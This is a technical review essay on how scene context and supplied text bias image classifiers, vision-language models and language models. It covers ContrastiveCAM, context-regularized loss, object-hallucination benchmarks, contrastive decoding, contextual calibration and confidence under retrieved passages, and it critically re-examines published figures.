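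In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Waterbirds-100, where the labels could refer to either the bird or the background, and scored it under both readings. For waterbirds on land, the network was right 43.4% of the time if the label referred to the bird and 56.6% of the time if it referred to the background. The figures add up to 100% because each answer was right under exactly one reading.

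The researchers then drew boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images (about 48), which supplied information that the labels lacked. Training the network to use evidence inside the boxes raised its accuracy as a bird classifier on this group from 43.4% to 56.1%. Training it to use evidence outside the boxes raised its accuracy as a background classifier from 56.6% to 62.8%.

Petryk and colleagues used words to specify which part of an image a classifier should rely on. They gave the phrase "a photo of a bird" to CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and used it to locate the bird in each training image. They then penalized their classifier for being sensitive to pixels elsewhere. Average accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background rose from 69.8% to 79.7%. When they used phrases such as "a photo of a landscape" to direct the classifier to the background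 instead, its accuracy on backgrounds rose from 86.8% to 89.0%.

Their two starting figures, 69.8% for birds and 86.8% for backgrounds, add up to 156.6%. A single network's two scores can add up to at most 150%, because on a mismatched image an answer that is right for the bird is wrong for the background. The training images were the same, but the validation images included mismatched cases labelled for the task at hand, so the researchers most likely used those images to choose different versions of the network. Even a small amount of information about mismatched cases can change which solution a researcher ends up with.

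Including a small share of mismatched images in training can have a large effect on accuracy. In the standard Waterbirds dataset, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Waterbirds-100 has no such training images. Petryk and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 73% of images in its worst combination of bird and background after training on the standard version, and 34% after training on Waterbirds-100.

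### Heatmaps and the arbitrary constant

Researchers often check whether a network used the bird or the background by looking at a heatmap of the cells that contributed to its answer. The most common heatmaps are called *class activation maps*, or CAMs. Draelos and Carin's version, HiResCAM, shows exactly the cell contributions in the sum above. Grad-CAM, a more popular version, first averages some of the weights over the whole image. This makes no difference for ResNet-50, but for other networks Grad-CAM can highlight places that contributed nothing. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a trained network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM methods still gave that part positive scores.

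An exact map can also mislead, because adding the same number to one cell in every class's map doesn't change the softmax output, just as adding the same number to every logit doesn't. The table shows the duck in the forest split into bird cells and land cells, with 10 then added to the bird cells for both classes.

| Map | Bird cells | Land cells | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 3 | 0 | 3 |
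| Landbird | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Waterbird, after the addition | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Landbird, after the addition | 11 | 4 | 15 |

The prediction is "landbird" at 88% before and after, and the bird favours "waterbird" by 2 points both times. The first landbird map shows that the land was mostly responsible for the prediction, but the second appears to show that the network recognized a landbird from the bird itself.

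*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows how a network can arrive at such a constant. If a feature's weight rises slightly by the same amount for every class, all the logits rise together and the probabilities stay the same, but every heatmap gets brighter wherever the feature is active. Subtracting a large constant can make positive contributions negative, which erases the highlighted region in the many heatmaps that show only positive values. Ordinary training does not correct either problem, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) had already raised the same objection to class activation maps.

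Setpal and Liu remove the constant by subtracting one class's map from another's. If $A_k$ is the HiResCAM for class $k$, their *ContrastiveCAM* for class $k$ against class $k'$ is

$$C_{(k,k')}=A_k-A_{k'}$$

Whatever number one adds to a cell for all classes cancels. In the table, waterbird minus landbird gives +2 for the bird cells and −4 for the land cells, both before and after the addition. These differences also determine the probability:

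$$p_k=\frac{1}{\sum_{k'}\exp\bigl(-\sum_i C_{(k,k'),i}\bigr)}$$

For "waterbird" this is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, which leaves 88% for "landbird". A cell whose value is zero in every such comparison has no effect on the prediction. This applies to cells of the feature grid, not to pixels, so the pixels under a zero cell may still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells.

Setpal and Liu show examples from a network trained with the method of Petryk and colleagues. HiResCAM highlighted the object even though the network had predicted the class that usually accompanied the background, while ContrastiveCAM showed the background as the main contributor. Anyone who trained a network until its ordinary heatmaps looked right could have missed this reliance on the background. A two-class classifier with a single logit doesn't have this problem, because that logit already represents the difference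 between the two classes' scores.

### What the 46% measures

Setpal and Liu report that the context accounts for 46% of the prediction score of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-100 "compared to the influence from the object". This wording could suggest that the background has 46% as much influence as the bird. The formula defines a different quantity:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{context}}|C_i|}{\sum_{i}|C_i|}$$

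$C_i$ is the contribution of cell $i$ to the correct class, minus its average contribution over all classes. The denominator covers the entire image, so the background supplies 46% of the total and the bird 54%. The background's influence is therefore about 85% of the bird's.

The absolute values also mean that $R$ measures how much background evidence a network uses, but not whether that evidence helped or hurt the answer. If all the cells in each region agree, the duck from the first table has an $R$ of 4/6, or 67%, both on water and on land, although the background supports the right answer in one picture and overturns it in the other. Two background cells that contribute +3 and −3 add 6 to the numerator, even though they have no net effect on the answer.

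Relying on the background does harm accuracy. When the pairings were reversed, the network classified 41% of the birds correctly. Since there are only two classes, it gave the answer suggested by the background for the other 59%.

The background's share of the prediction varied widely across other datasets. On Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 classes chosen because networks rely heavily on the object's surroundings, it was 69%. With the object covered by a grey box, the network still classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 96% when the object was visible. For one photograph of a baseball player, the playing field supplied 61% of the prediction. On a version of ImageNet with replaced backgrounds, the background's share was 32%, and accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%.

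These experiments do not include the average confidence of wrong answers, though Setpal and Liu show individual errors with high confidence. Indirect evidence suggests that such errors are common. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found that most conventionally trained networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

### A loss that penalizes background evidence

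With ContrastiveCAMs, Setpal and Liu could change the loss so that background evidence no longer lowers it. Their *context-regularized cross-entropy* (CR-CE) needs a mask for each training image that marks which cells belong to the object. In the two-class case, if $c_i$ is the contribution of background cell $i$ towards the correct class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CR-CE}}=\ln\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(-o+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{context}}|c_i|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

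Replacing each $|c_i|$ with $-c_i$ turns this loss back into ordinary cross-entropy. The next table shows both losses for the duck, again with +2 from the bird and background cells that all agree.

| Background contribution | Ordinary cross-entropy | CR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| +4 (water) | 0.0025 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| −4 (land) | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The water background is the best case under ordinary cross-entropy, but under CR-CE it is as bad as the land background. The network can reduce its CR-CE loss only by strengthening the evidence from the bird or weakening the evidence from the background, whichever class the background favors. CR-CE takes the absolute value of each cell separately, so positive and negative background cells cannot cancel.

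Earlier methods of this type keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for using the background. The two terms then conflict on every background cell with useful information, and the researcher has to choose how strongly to weight the penalty. CR-CE avoids this conflict. In Waterbirds-100, the mask also identifies the bird as the part that defines the class, which the labels alone do not.

The network needs masks only during training, and they can be rough. For ImageNet, Setpal and Liu generated them with an existing segmentation network. They also rotated, moved and resized masks until they overlapped the originals by only about half. Accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images barely changed, from 73.3% to 72.6%, but in the hardest test on Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures, it fell from 87.5% to 82.2%.

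### Gains and costs

The results below are percentages for ResNet-50 with the standard 7 × 7 grid. The Spawrious test pairs dog breeds with backgrounds they never appeared against in training.

| Test | Ordinary cross-entropy | CR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100, usual pairing | 98.7 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds-100, reversed pairing | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| Spawrious, hardest test | 81.5 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, original backgrounds | 82.9 | 81.9 |
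| ImageNet, replaced backgrounds | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Hard-ImageNet, object visible | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| Hard-ImageNet, object behind a grey box | 79.4 | 45.8 |

Lower figures are better in the last row, because there is no longer an object to recognize. CR-CE cut the background's share of the prediction on Waterbirds-100 from 46% to 13%. A finer grid of 14 × 14 cells, which separates birds from backgrounds more precisely, reduced the share to 10% and raised accuracy on reversed pairings to 79%.

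CR-CE lowered accuracy in every test where the usual context was present. This follows from Bayes' rule, since the network discards information that was still valid. Rao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained networks to focus on objects in everyday photographs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the context is misleading. On Waterbirds, CR-CE is more accurate overall if more than about 12% of the images have mismatched backgrounds. On ImageNet, it is more accurate overall only if more than half of the images have replaced backgrounds, or more than about a third with the finer grid.

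This drawback probably affects mainly ambiguous inputs. CR-CE applies the same penalty whether the bird is sharp or blurred, whereas CRTNet can give the scene more weight when the target is unclear. For the blurred shape in the workshop, ignoring the room lowers the justified confidence in "drill" from 90% to 50%. Setpal and Liu did not test clear and blurred objects separately or report calibration error, so it is unknown whether CR-CE's remaining mistakes are any less confident.

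On Waterbirds, a simpler method did better. The researchers doubled the training set by pasting each bird onto a background typical of the other class, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on this set was right on 91% of the reversed pairings. But the test images were made in almost the same way, and on the hardest Spawrious test the method reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 43.0%. The comparison suggests some caution about Waterbirds results in general, because a method can do well on them if it resembles the procedure used to make the dataset.

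CR-CE also depends on each cell of the feature grid corresponding roughly to a place in the image. Transformers, which many current image models use, mix information from all parts of the image, so Setpal and Liu's method does not naturally extend to them.

### Shifting the context at test time

CR-CE has to act during training. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, propose a method called CONTXT that leaves a trained network's weights alone and alters its internal features as it processes an image. They first collect several images of a context, such as farms, and average the network's features at one layer to get a context vector $v_{\text{farm}}$. For a new image with features $h$, they then compute

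$$h' = h+\alpha\,(v_{\text{farm}}-h)$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the features towards the farm, and a negative one moves them away. A second term of the same form can remove another context. If the network adds the farm and removes the beach with equal strength $\alpha$, the image's own features cancel out of the two differences and leave

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(v_{\text{farm}}-v_{\text{beach}})$$

In this case CONTXT adds the same vector to every image. It replaces one kind of background evidence with another, while CR-CE trains the network to use less background evidence of any kind.

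In the main example, VGG19, an older image network trained on ImageNet, confidently identified a photograph of a cow on a beach as a French bulldog. Delanois and colleagues made vectors for farms, beaches and cities from six to eight internet images each. As they added more of the farm vector, the answer changed to "ox", but only over a narrow range of strengths and with low confidence. It then became "barn", because at $\alpha=1$ the formula leaves only the features of an average farm. When they also removed the beach, "ox" was the top answer over a wider range and with higher confidence. Adding the city vector never produced "ox", whether or not they removed the beach.

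They also tested the method on two larger datasets, one with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, and one with wildlife pictures from different camera locations. They trained the classifier on one style or location and tested it on all of them. Adding the training context did little by itself and lowered accuracy at high strengths. Removing the test context gave small but steady gains. Doing both raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar styles and locations by 8–10%, with no loss on the familiar one. These gains are the best results from many combinations of strengths, so a user who had to choose the strengths in advance might see smaller gains.

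CONTXT needs no object masks and can be switched off for ordinary images, which avoids the loss of accuracy seen with CR-CE. But someone has to know which context the image comes from and which one to replace it with. This matters most for confidence, because part of the added confidence in "ox" for the cow photograph comes from a farm that is not in the picture. The city test shows that an arbitrary scene does not work, but it does not show that the farm vector would leave predictions for other animals unchanged. A better test would be to apply the same shift to a photograph of an actual French bulldog on the beach. If the classifier then labeled the dog an ox, the method would have replaced one misleading background with another.

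## Vision-language models and objects that the scene suggests

An image classifier always has something in the photograph to name, but a user can ask a vision-language model about an object that may not be there. The model can make two opposite errors. In a *false report*, usually called object hallucination, it says that an absent object is present because the scene makes it likely. In a *false denial*, it says that a present object is absent because the object does not fit the scene. *ORIC* gives an example of each from GPT-5, which reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none and overlooked a prominent train in an office.

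A false report of an object can be a reasonable guess if the object is hard to detect. Suppose that 75 of every 100 baseball photographs show a ball, and that a model fails to detect 40% of the balls but never detects one that isn't there. It will detect no ball in 55 photographs, 30 of which do contain one. If asked whether those photographs show a ball, the model's better guess is "yes", although that is right only about 55% of the time. If the model missed only 5% of the balls, it would detect none in about 29 photographs, of which about 4 contain one, and "no" would be the better guess. A count of false reports therefore cannot show whether a model relied too much on the scene or detected the object poorly.

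### Likely objects and random objects

*ORIC* measures the influence of the scene by comparing absent objects that suit it with absent objects picked at random, using 2,000 questions about everyday photographs. To find absent objects that suited the scene, the researchers used CLIP to score how well each object's name matched the photograph, and kept the objects with the highest scores. To find objects that were present but unexpected, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a photograph, asked whether a particular smaller one would be there too, and kept the smaller objects for which it answered "no". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

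| Model | Present, random | Present, unexpected | Absent, random | Absent, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 | 74.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 | 68.8 | 97.8 | 81.8 |
| Emu3 | 67.3 | 48.8 | 97.3 | 81.2 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.5 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 53.1 |

Every model falsely reported likely objects at least three times as often as random ones. False denials rose by a smaller factor when the objects were unexpected, though every model except Grounding DINO made more false denials than false reports with random objects. Some of the rise in false denials could be due to size, since the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. But accuracy was also lower for large objects in *ORIC* than in POPE, an older yes/no test with more ordinary pairings. GPT-5 recognized 84% of the large objects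 in *ORIC* and 94% of those in POPE.

Grounding DINO is an object detector, which draws boxes around named objects and does not write text. It still reported 47% of the absent objects that the scene suggested, so this error does not require a chatbot's language model. The researchers chose objects that CLIP rated as good matches for the image, which may have raised the detector's error rate.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, chose likely objects by counting which ones appear together. Their benchmark, HalluScope, uses *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

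$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose 2% of photographs contain a baseball cap, 3% contain a bat and 1.2% contain both. If the two were unrelated, 0.06% would contain both, so they appear together 20 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is ln 20, or 3.0. For each absent object, the researchers added up its PMI with every object in the photograph, counting negative values as zero, and chose the object with the highest total. For a photograph with a bat, a belt and sunglasses, the chosen object was a baseball cap, and the random absent object was a statue.

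Adding up PMI treats the objects as independent clues, so several objects from the same baseball game can each count as separate evidence for a cap. It also ignores how common the candidate object is overall. The totals are good enough for choosing misleading questions, but they do not measure how confident a model should be that the cap is there.

| Model | Present | Absent, random | Absent, likely | Absent, likely and taken for granted |
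|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

The last column is for questions such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", where a correct answer must not treat the cap as present. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that misleading wording causes more hallucinations than co-occurrence does. But all of these questions were about likely objects, so to measure the effect of the wording alone, they would also have needed questions that take a random object for granted, such as one about the statue's material. The results for Qwen2-VL may also be too favourable, because the researchers used that model to check doubtful labels.

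Training can reduce false reports of absent objects but increase false denials of present ones. Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to prefer answers that matched the image. Its accuracy on absent objects that the scene suggested rose from 58.5% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on present objects fell from 94.9% to 84.3%, so part of the gain came from answering "no" more often. In *ORIC*, by contrast, training Qwen3-VL on 600 questions improved its accuracy on both absent objects, from 84.7% to 89.8%, and present ones, from 74.6% to 75.9%.

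### Ten questions about one scene

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate weak perception from reliance on context by asking ten questions about each of 124 scenes. They used an image generator to make scenes that each contained one object that did not belong there, and then to remove another object that one would expect to see. The ten questions are:

- Four about the unusual object, with the full picture. One is neutral. In the other three, the user first claims to suspect, believe or be certain that the object is not there.
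- Four about the missing object, with the full picture and the same increasing levels of certainty.
- Two neutral questions about the unusual object, with the picture cropped first to the object and its neighbours and then to the object alone.

The image stays the same as the user becomes more certain, so any change in the answer must come from the user's claim. If a model still answers that the object is absent when given a crop of only the object and a neutral question, the likely cause is weak perception. An error that disappears after cropping is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute it to poor use of the visual evidence in a cluttered picture, but cropping also removes the scene that made the object seem out of place. Blurring the background without enlarging the object would help separate these explanations.

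The benchmark summarizes the answers in two scores. *PerceptionAbility* is the percentage of unusual objects that a model recognizes in the crops. *PriorRobust* is calculated from two curves that show error rates across the four levels of certainty, one for present objects (false denials) and one for missing objects (false reports). The area under each curve is expressed as a percentage of the maximum, and the average of the two areas is subtracted from 100. For example, false denial rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% give an area of 31.7%, and false report rates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 15% give an area of 10%, so the score is 79.2.

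A model that made 40% false denials at every level and no false reports would score 80, even though the user's claims had no effect on it. So a low PriorRobust score can partly reflect errors the model would have made anyway. The score also measures resistance to what a user says about the picture, which is a different kind of context from the scene.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects denied | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
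|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9 | 39.9 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 40.1 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1 | 55.8 | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 39.9 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 19.5 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 18.0 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 7.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognized cropped objects about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but fell far behind them when it was given the full picture and the user's false claims. Size alone did not fix this, since InternVL2.5-78B had a slightly lower PriorRobust score than the 8B version.

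LLaVA apparently just agreed with the user much of the time. Its published scores imply that, with the full picture, it said "yes" for about 22% of the questions about present objects and 62% of those about missing ones. (The claims about missing objects presumably said that the object was there, because a denial would have pointed to the correct answer.)

The three commercial models had similar accuracy but made different errors. GPT-5.2 answered "no" for 19.5% of the objects that were present, while 2.4% of its "yes" answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash answered "no" for 7.5% of the objects that were present, and 9.5% of its "yes" answers were wrong. Small differences in accuracy mean little because the published scores imply that the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes" varied between models, from 60% to about 67%. These three were the newest models in this section's studies,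 and their developers have since released newer ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of user certainty and crop. Stronger claims led to more false denials even when the picture showed only the object, and tighter crops led to fewer at every level of certainty. The two effects were roughly independent, much as Barua and colleagues found for text passages and images. The exception was the 4B model, which denied nearly every object when the user claimed to be certain, whatever the crop. A smaller test with 50 real photographs showed the same general trends.

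### Where the error arises

Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, which turns the image into features, and a language model, which writes the answer. A smaller network called a projector connects them. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the encoder's features still contain the right information when the full model gives a wrong answer. They collected POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, so they could measure the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". Deciding from this similarity whether the object was present gave the right answer to 83% of the questions. They concluded that object hallucinations come mainly from the language model's expectations.

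The 83% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, and always answering "yes" would have scored almost as well. The encoder test detected 98% of the present objects, but it also reported about 85% of the absent ones as present. Most of LLaVA's mistakes in this set were denials that a present object was there, and in those cases the encoder may well have had information that the full model did not use. The result gives almost no reason to attribute LLaVA's false reports of absent objects to the language model instead of the encoder.

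Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with and without the image, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image had less effect when the model was wrong. The language model could have overridden good visual evidence, or little evidence could have reached it, in which case Bayes' rule would also keep the probabilities close to their values without the image. Either way, the divergence may be a useful internal signal of errors.

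Models also falsely report objects that no question mentions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, masked objects in photographs and had models describe each picture ten times. They kept a picture if the model named the hidden object in at least five descriptions. Typical objects were a sink in a kitchen and a train on a railway. The final benchmark contains about 800 pictures that misled every model used in the selection, so it can't be used to measure how common the error is. If the mask left a visible patch, naming the object could be a sensible guess about what was behind it.

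Yang and colleagues attribute these errors to language, because a model that has written "kitchen" is likely to write "sink" soon after. The results for Grounding DINO suggest that the kitchen's appearance could have the same effect without the word. One could separate the two effects by fixing the first words of the description and varying only the picture.

### Giving the image more weight

The decoding method in *NoLan* needs no further training. For each new word, it runs the model once with the image and text and once with the text alone. If $l_m$ and $l_u$ are the two sets of logits, the corrected logits are

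$$l=l_m+\alpha\,(l_m-l_u)$$

Ren and colleagues describe this as suppressing the language model's expectations. For a yes/no question, let $t$ be the log-odds of "yes" from the text alone and $v$ the amount that the image adds. The original log-odds are $t+v$, and the corrected log-odds are

$$(t+v)+\alpha v=t+(1+\alpha)\,v$$

So the expectation from the text remains, but the image counts more. In the basic version, $\alpha$ is 1 and the image counts twice. A second version, NoLan-Plus, varies $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.6, using larger values when the image has had little effect on the output.

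Suppose the text adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" and the image subtracts 0.8. The probability of "yes" is then 55%. Doubling the image's contribution lowers the log-odds to −0.6 and the probability to 35%, which corrects the false report.

However, the image contains the scene as well as the target, so the method also amplifies misleading visual context. If a kitchen adds 2 to the log-odds of "sink" and the empty counter subtracts 1.5, the image's net contribution is +0.5. If the text creates no expectation either way, the method raises the probability of a sink from 62% to 73%, making the false report more confident.

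Useful visual context has the same problem. For the blurred drill in the workshop, the justified confidence was 90%. If all the evidence for the drill comes from the image, the basic version raises this to 98.8%, as if the model had counted the workshop twice. The method therefore keeps useful visual context but can give it too much weight. Useful information in the text loses influence relative to the image.

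The POPE results fit this analysis. The table shows error rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, calculated from the published precision and recall. The likely objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture.

| Error | Ordinary decoding | NoLan-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, random objects | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| False reports, likely objects | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| False denials | 27% | 24% |

NoLan-Plus removed about two thirds of the false reports of random objects, but less than 40% of the false reports of likely objects. One would expect this difference if it strengthens the evidence from the scene along with the evidence from the target.

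Part of the improvement may come from less randomness in the answers rather than better use of the image. Ordinary decoding in these tests drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that gave the right answer a probability of 80% would still be wrong one time in five. Any method that makes the probabilities more extreme reduces such errors, even if the most probable answer stays the same. In the tests by Khayatan and colleagues, an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on 87.6% of POPE questions, compared with an average of 85.4% for NoLan-Plus in the tests by Ren and colleagues. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but NoLan-Plus needs to be compared with always choosing the most probable answer.

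Results on broader tests were mixed. On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, NoLan-Plus raised the overall score of the model InstructBLIP-7B from 25.2 to 27.0. But the model's score fell from 16.2 to 13.6 for reading text in images and from 22.3 to 16.7 for spatial questions. These tests do not separate helpful from misleading context, so they cannot show whether lost context caused the declines. The newest models Ren and colleagues tested are from the Qwen2.5-VL series.

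They also found that NoLan-Plus reduced the entropy of LLaVA's output on POPE from 0.65 to 0.38, and interpreted this as a sign of better calibration. But a model that is always certain has zero entropy even if half its answers are wrong, and amplifying the evidence from the image will usually lower entropy whether or not the answers improve.

The results from the other benchmarks don't measure confidence, so a false report at 51% counts the same as one at 99%, although *ORIC* describes some false denials as overconfident. *HII-DPO* comes a little closer. Its ten descriptions per picture show how consistently a model names an object that isn't in the picture, but it uses them to select pictures, not to check calibration. Recording the probability of "yes" for likely and random objects in the same photographs would show whether the scene produces hesitant errors, which a user could catch by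 checking low-confidence answers, or confident ones.

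## How prompts and retrieved passages change a language model's confidence

Developers often add worked examples to a language model's prompt to show what kind of answer they want. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program called a retriever finds passages related to the question, for instance in Wikipedia, and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use both what it learned in training and the supplied text. If the text provides relevant information that the model lacked, higher confidence is justified. Irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged, and passages that contradict each other should usually lower it.

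### Worked examples and an empty question

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that worked examples in a prompt can bias a language model's answer even when the input has no content to judge. They gave GPT-3 two labelled film comments, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), and then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". An unbiased model would assign "positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 assigned it 61.8%.

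Their correction, *contextual calibration*, divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label gets for "N/A":

$$s_k(x)=\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose a real comment gets 60% positive and 40% negative. The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer becomes "negative". The correction raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In log-odds, it subtracts 0.48, the amount the prompt contributes without any comment. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs without content, including an empty string.

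"Calibrate Before Use" traced the bias to GPT-3's tendency to favour labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When the prompt contained three positive examples followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test comments negative. Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54% to 93%. Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

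Zhao and colleagues compare contextual calibration to zeroing a weighing scale before use. Despite its name, the method does not aim to match confidence to accuracy. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it assumes an input without content should get equal probabilities. If 90% of the comments in actual use are positive and the examples reflect this, then 90% is the right confidence for an uninformative comment, as it was for the blurred drill in the workshop. Contextual calibration would reduce it to 50%, because it removes useful information about how common each label is along with accidental effects such as the order of the examples.

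*Batch Calibration* (2023) later found that "N/A" is not always free of content. When a model judges whether one sentence follows from another and "N/A" stands in for both, the two sentences match, and the model leans towards "yes". Zhou, Wan and colleagues instead estimated the bias by averaging the model's outputs over a batch of real inputs. But if most inputs in the batch really are positive, the average includes that real skew as well as the bias, and the correction removes both.

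The bias can also differ from one question to the next. Many systems choose new examples for each question. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that a single correction then misses part of the bias, while estimating it separately for every question takes a lot of computation. Free-form answers are a larger obstacle because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, these corrections all need a finite list of labels.

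Such corrections cannot restore information that the model's scores lack. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested several versions of the method, mainly on models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In nine test conditions, the scores contained no information about the question once the constant bias was removed. In eight of those conditions, none of the corrections worked, because moving a threshold cannot separate inputs that all have the same score.

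### A correct passage with company

Retrieved passages differ from worked examples in that they can contain the answer itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how they affect stated confidence in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The questions came from four datasets:

- Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries;
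- HotpotQA and Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts;
- StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several steps of reasoning.

The researchers used 800 questions from each dataset except Bamboogle, which supplied 150. They first ran a realistic test with passages that two retrievers found in Wikipedia. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which compares learned numerical representations of the texts. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

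| Model | ECE, BM25 | ECE, Contriever | AUROC, BM25 | AUROC, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.423 | 0.571 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.448 | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 |

The calibration errors were large, ranging from the smallest on StrategyQA (ECE 0.17 to 0.27) to the largest on Bamboogle (0.57 to 0.76). Part of this difference probably comes from the format. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions, so a guess is right about half the time, which limits how far a model's confidence can exceed its accuracy.

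Average ECE was even higher with a simple prompt and no passages (0.54 to 0.68) than with BM25 passages (0.42 to 0.52), so retrieval did not cause the poor calibration. But the quality of the passages made a large difference in a controlled test of two of the models. Each question came with a passage that supported the correct answer, either alone or with two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others to be irrelevant, related to the topic but insufficient to answer the question, or contradictory (supporting a wrong answer). The next table averages the results over the four datasets and the three possible positions of the correct passage.

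| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two contradictory | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Liu and colleagues also found that average stated confidence on Natural Questions and Bamboogle rose when they added irrelevant or related passages to the correct one. In one example, the question was about the party of the president who entered the Paris Agreement, and an irrelevant passage described how to make sourdough bread. Any confidence the bread passage adds is unjustified because it contains no evidence about presidents. The researchers suspect that the models respond to the sheer amount of text.

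The effect on calibration was modest, however. Irrelevant passages raised the DeepSeek model's ECE by 0.013, which could be chance, since the margin of error on each 800-question dataset is about 0.035. AUROC fell more clearly, especially for Llama, where it dropped from 0.68 to 0.55, making the model's confidence almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Contradictory passages left average confidence almost unchanged but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.4. The models picked one of the competing answers about as confidently as if nothing had contradicted it. ECE probably rose because accuracy fell sharply. For example, if average confidence stays at 95% while accuracy falls from 86% to 46%, the gap between them grows from 9 to 49 points.

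The right level of confidence depends on which answers the passages support. If three equally credible passages support three different answers, the text alone justifies only 33% confidence in any of them. On yes/no questions, the two passages that contradict the correct one both support the same wrong answer, so the text favours it by two to one. StrategyQA, which consists of yes/no questions, was the worst case for both models. Llama's AUROC there was between 0.29 and 0.40, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones. A model with good memory could still reject the false passages, but it would need some basis for relying on its memory over two pieces of text.

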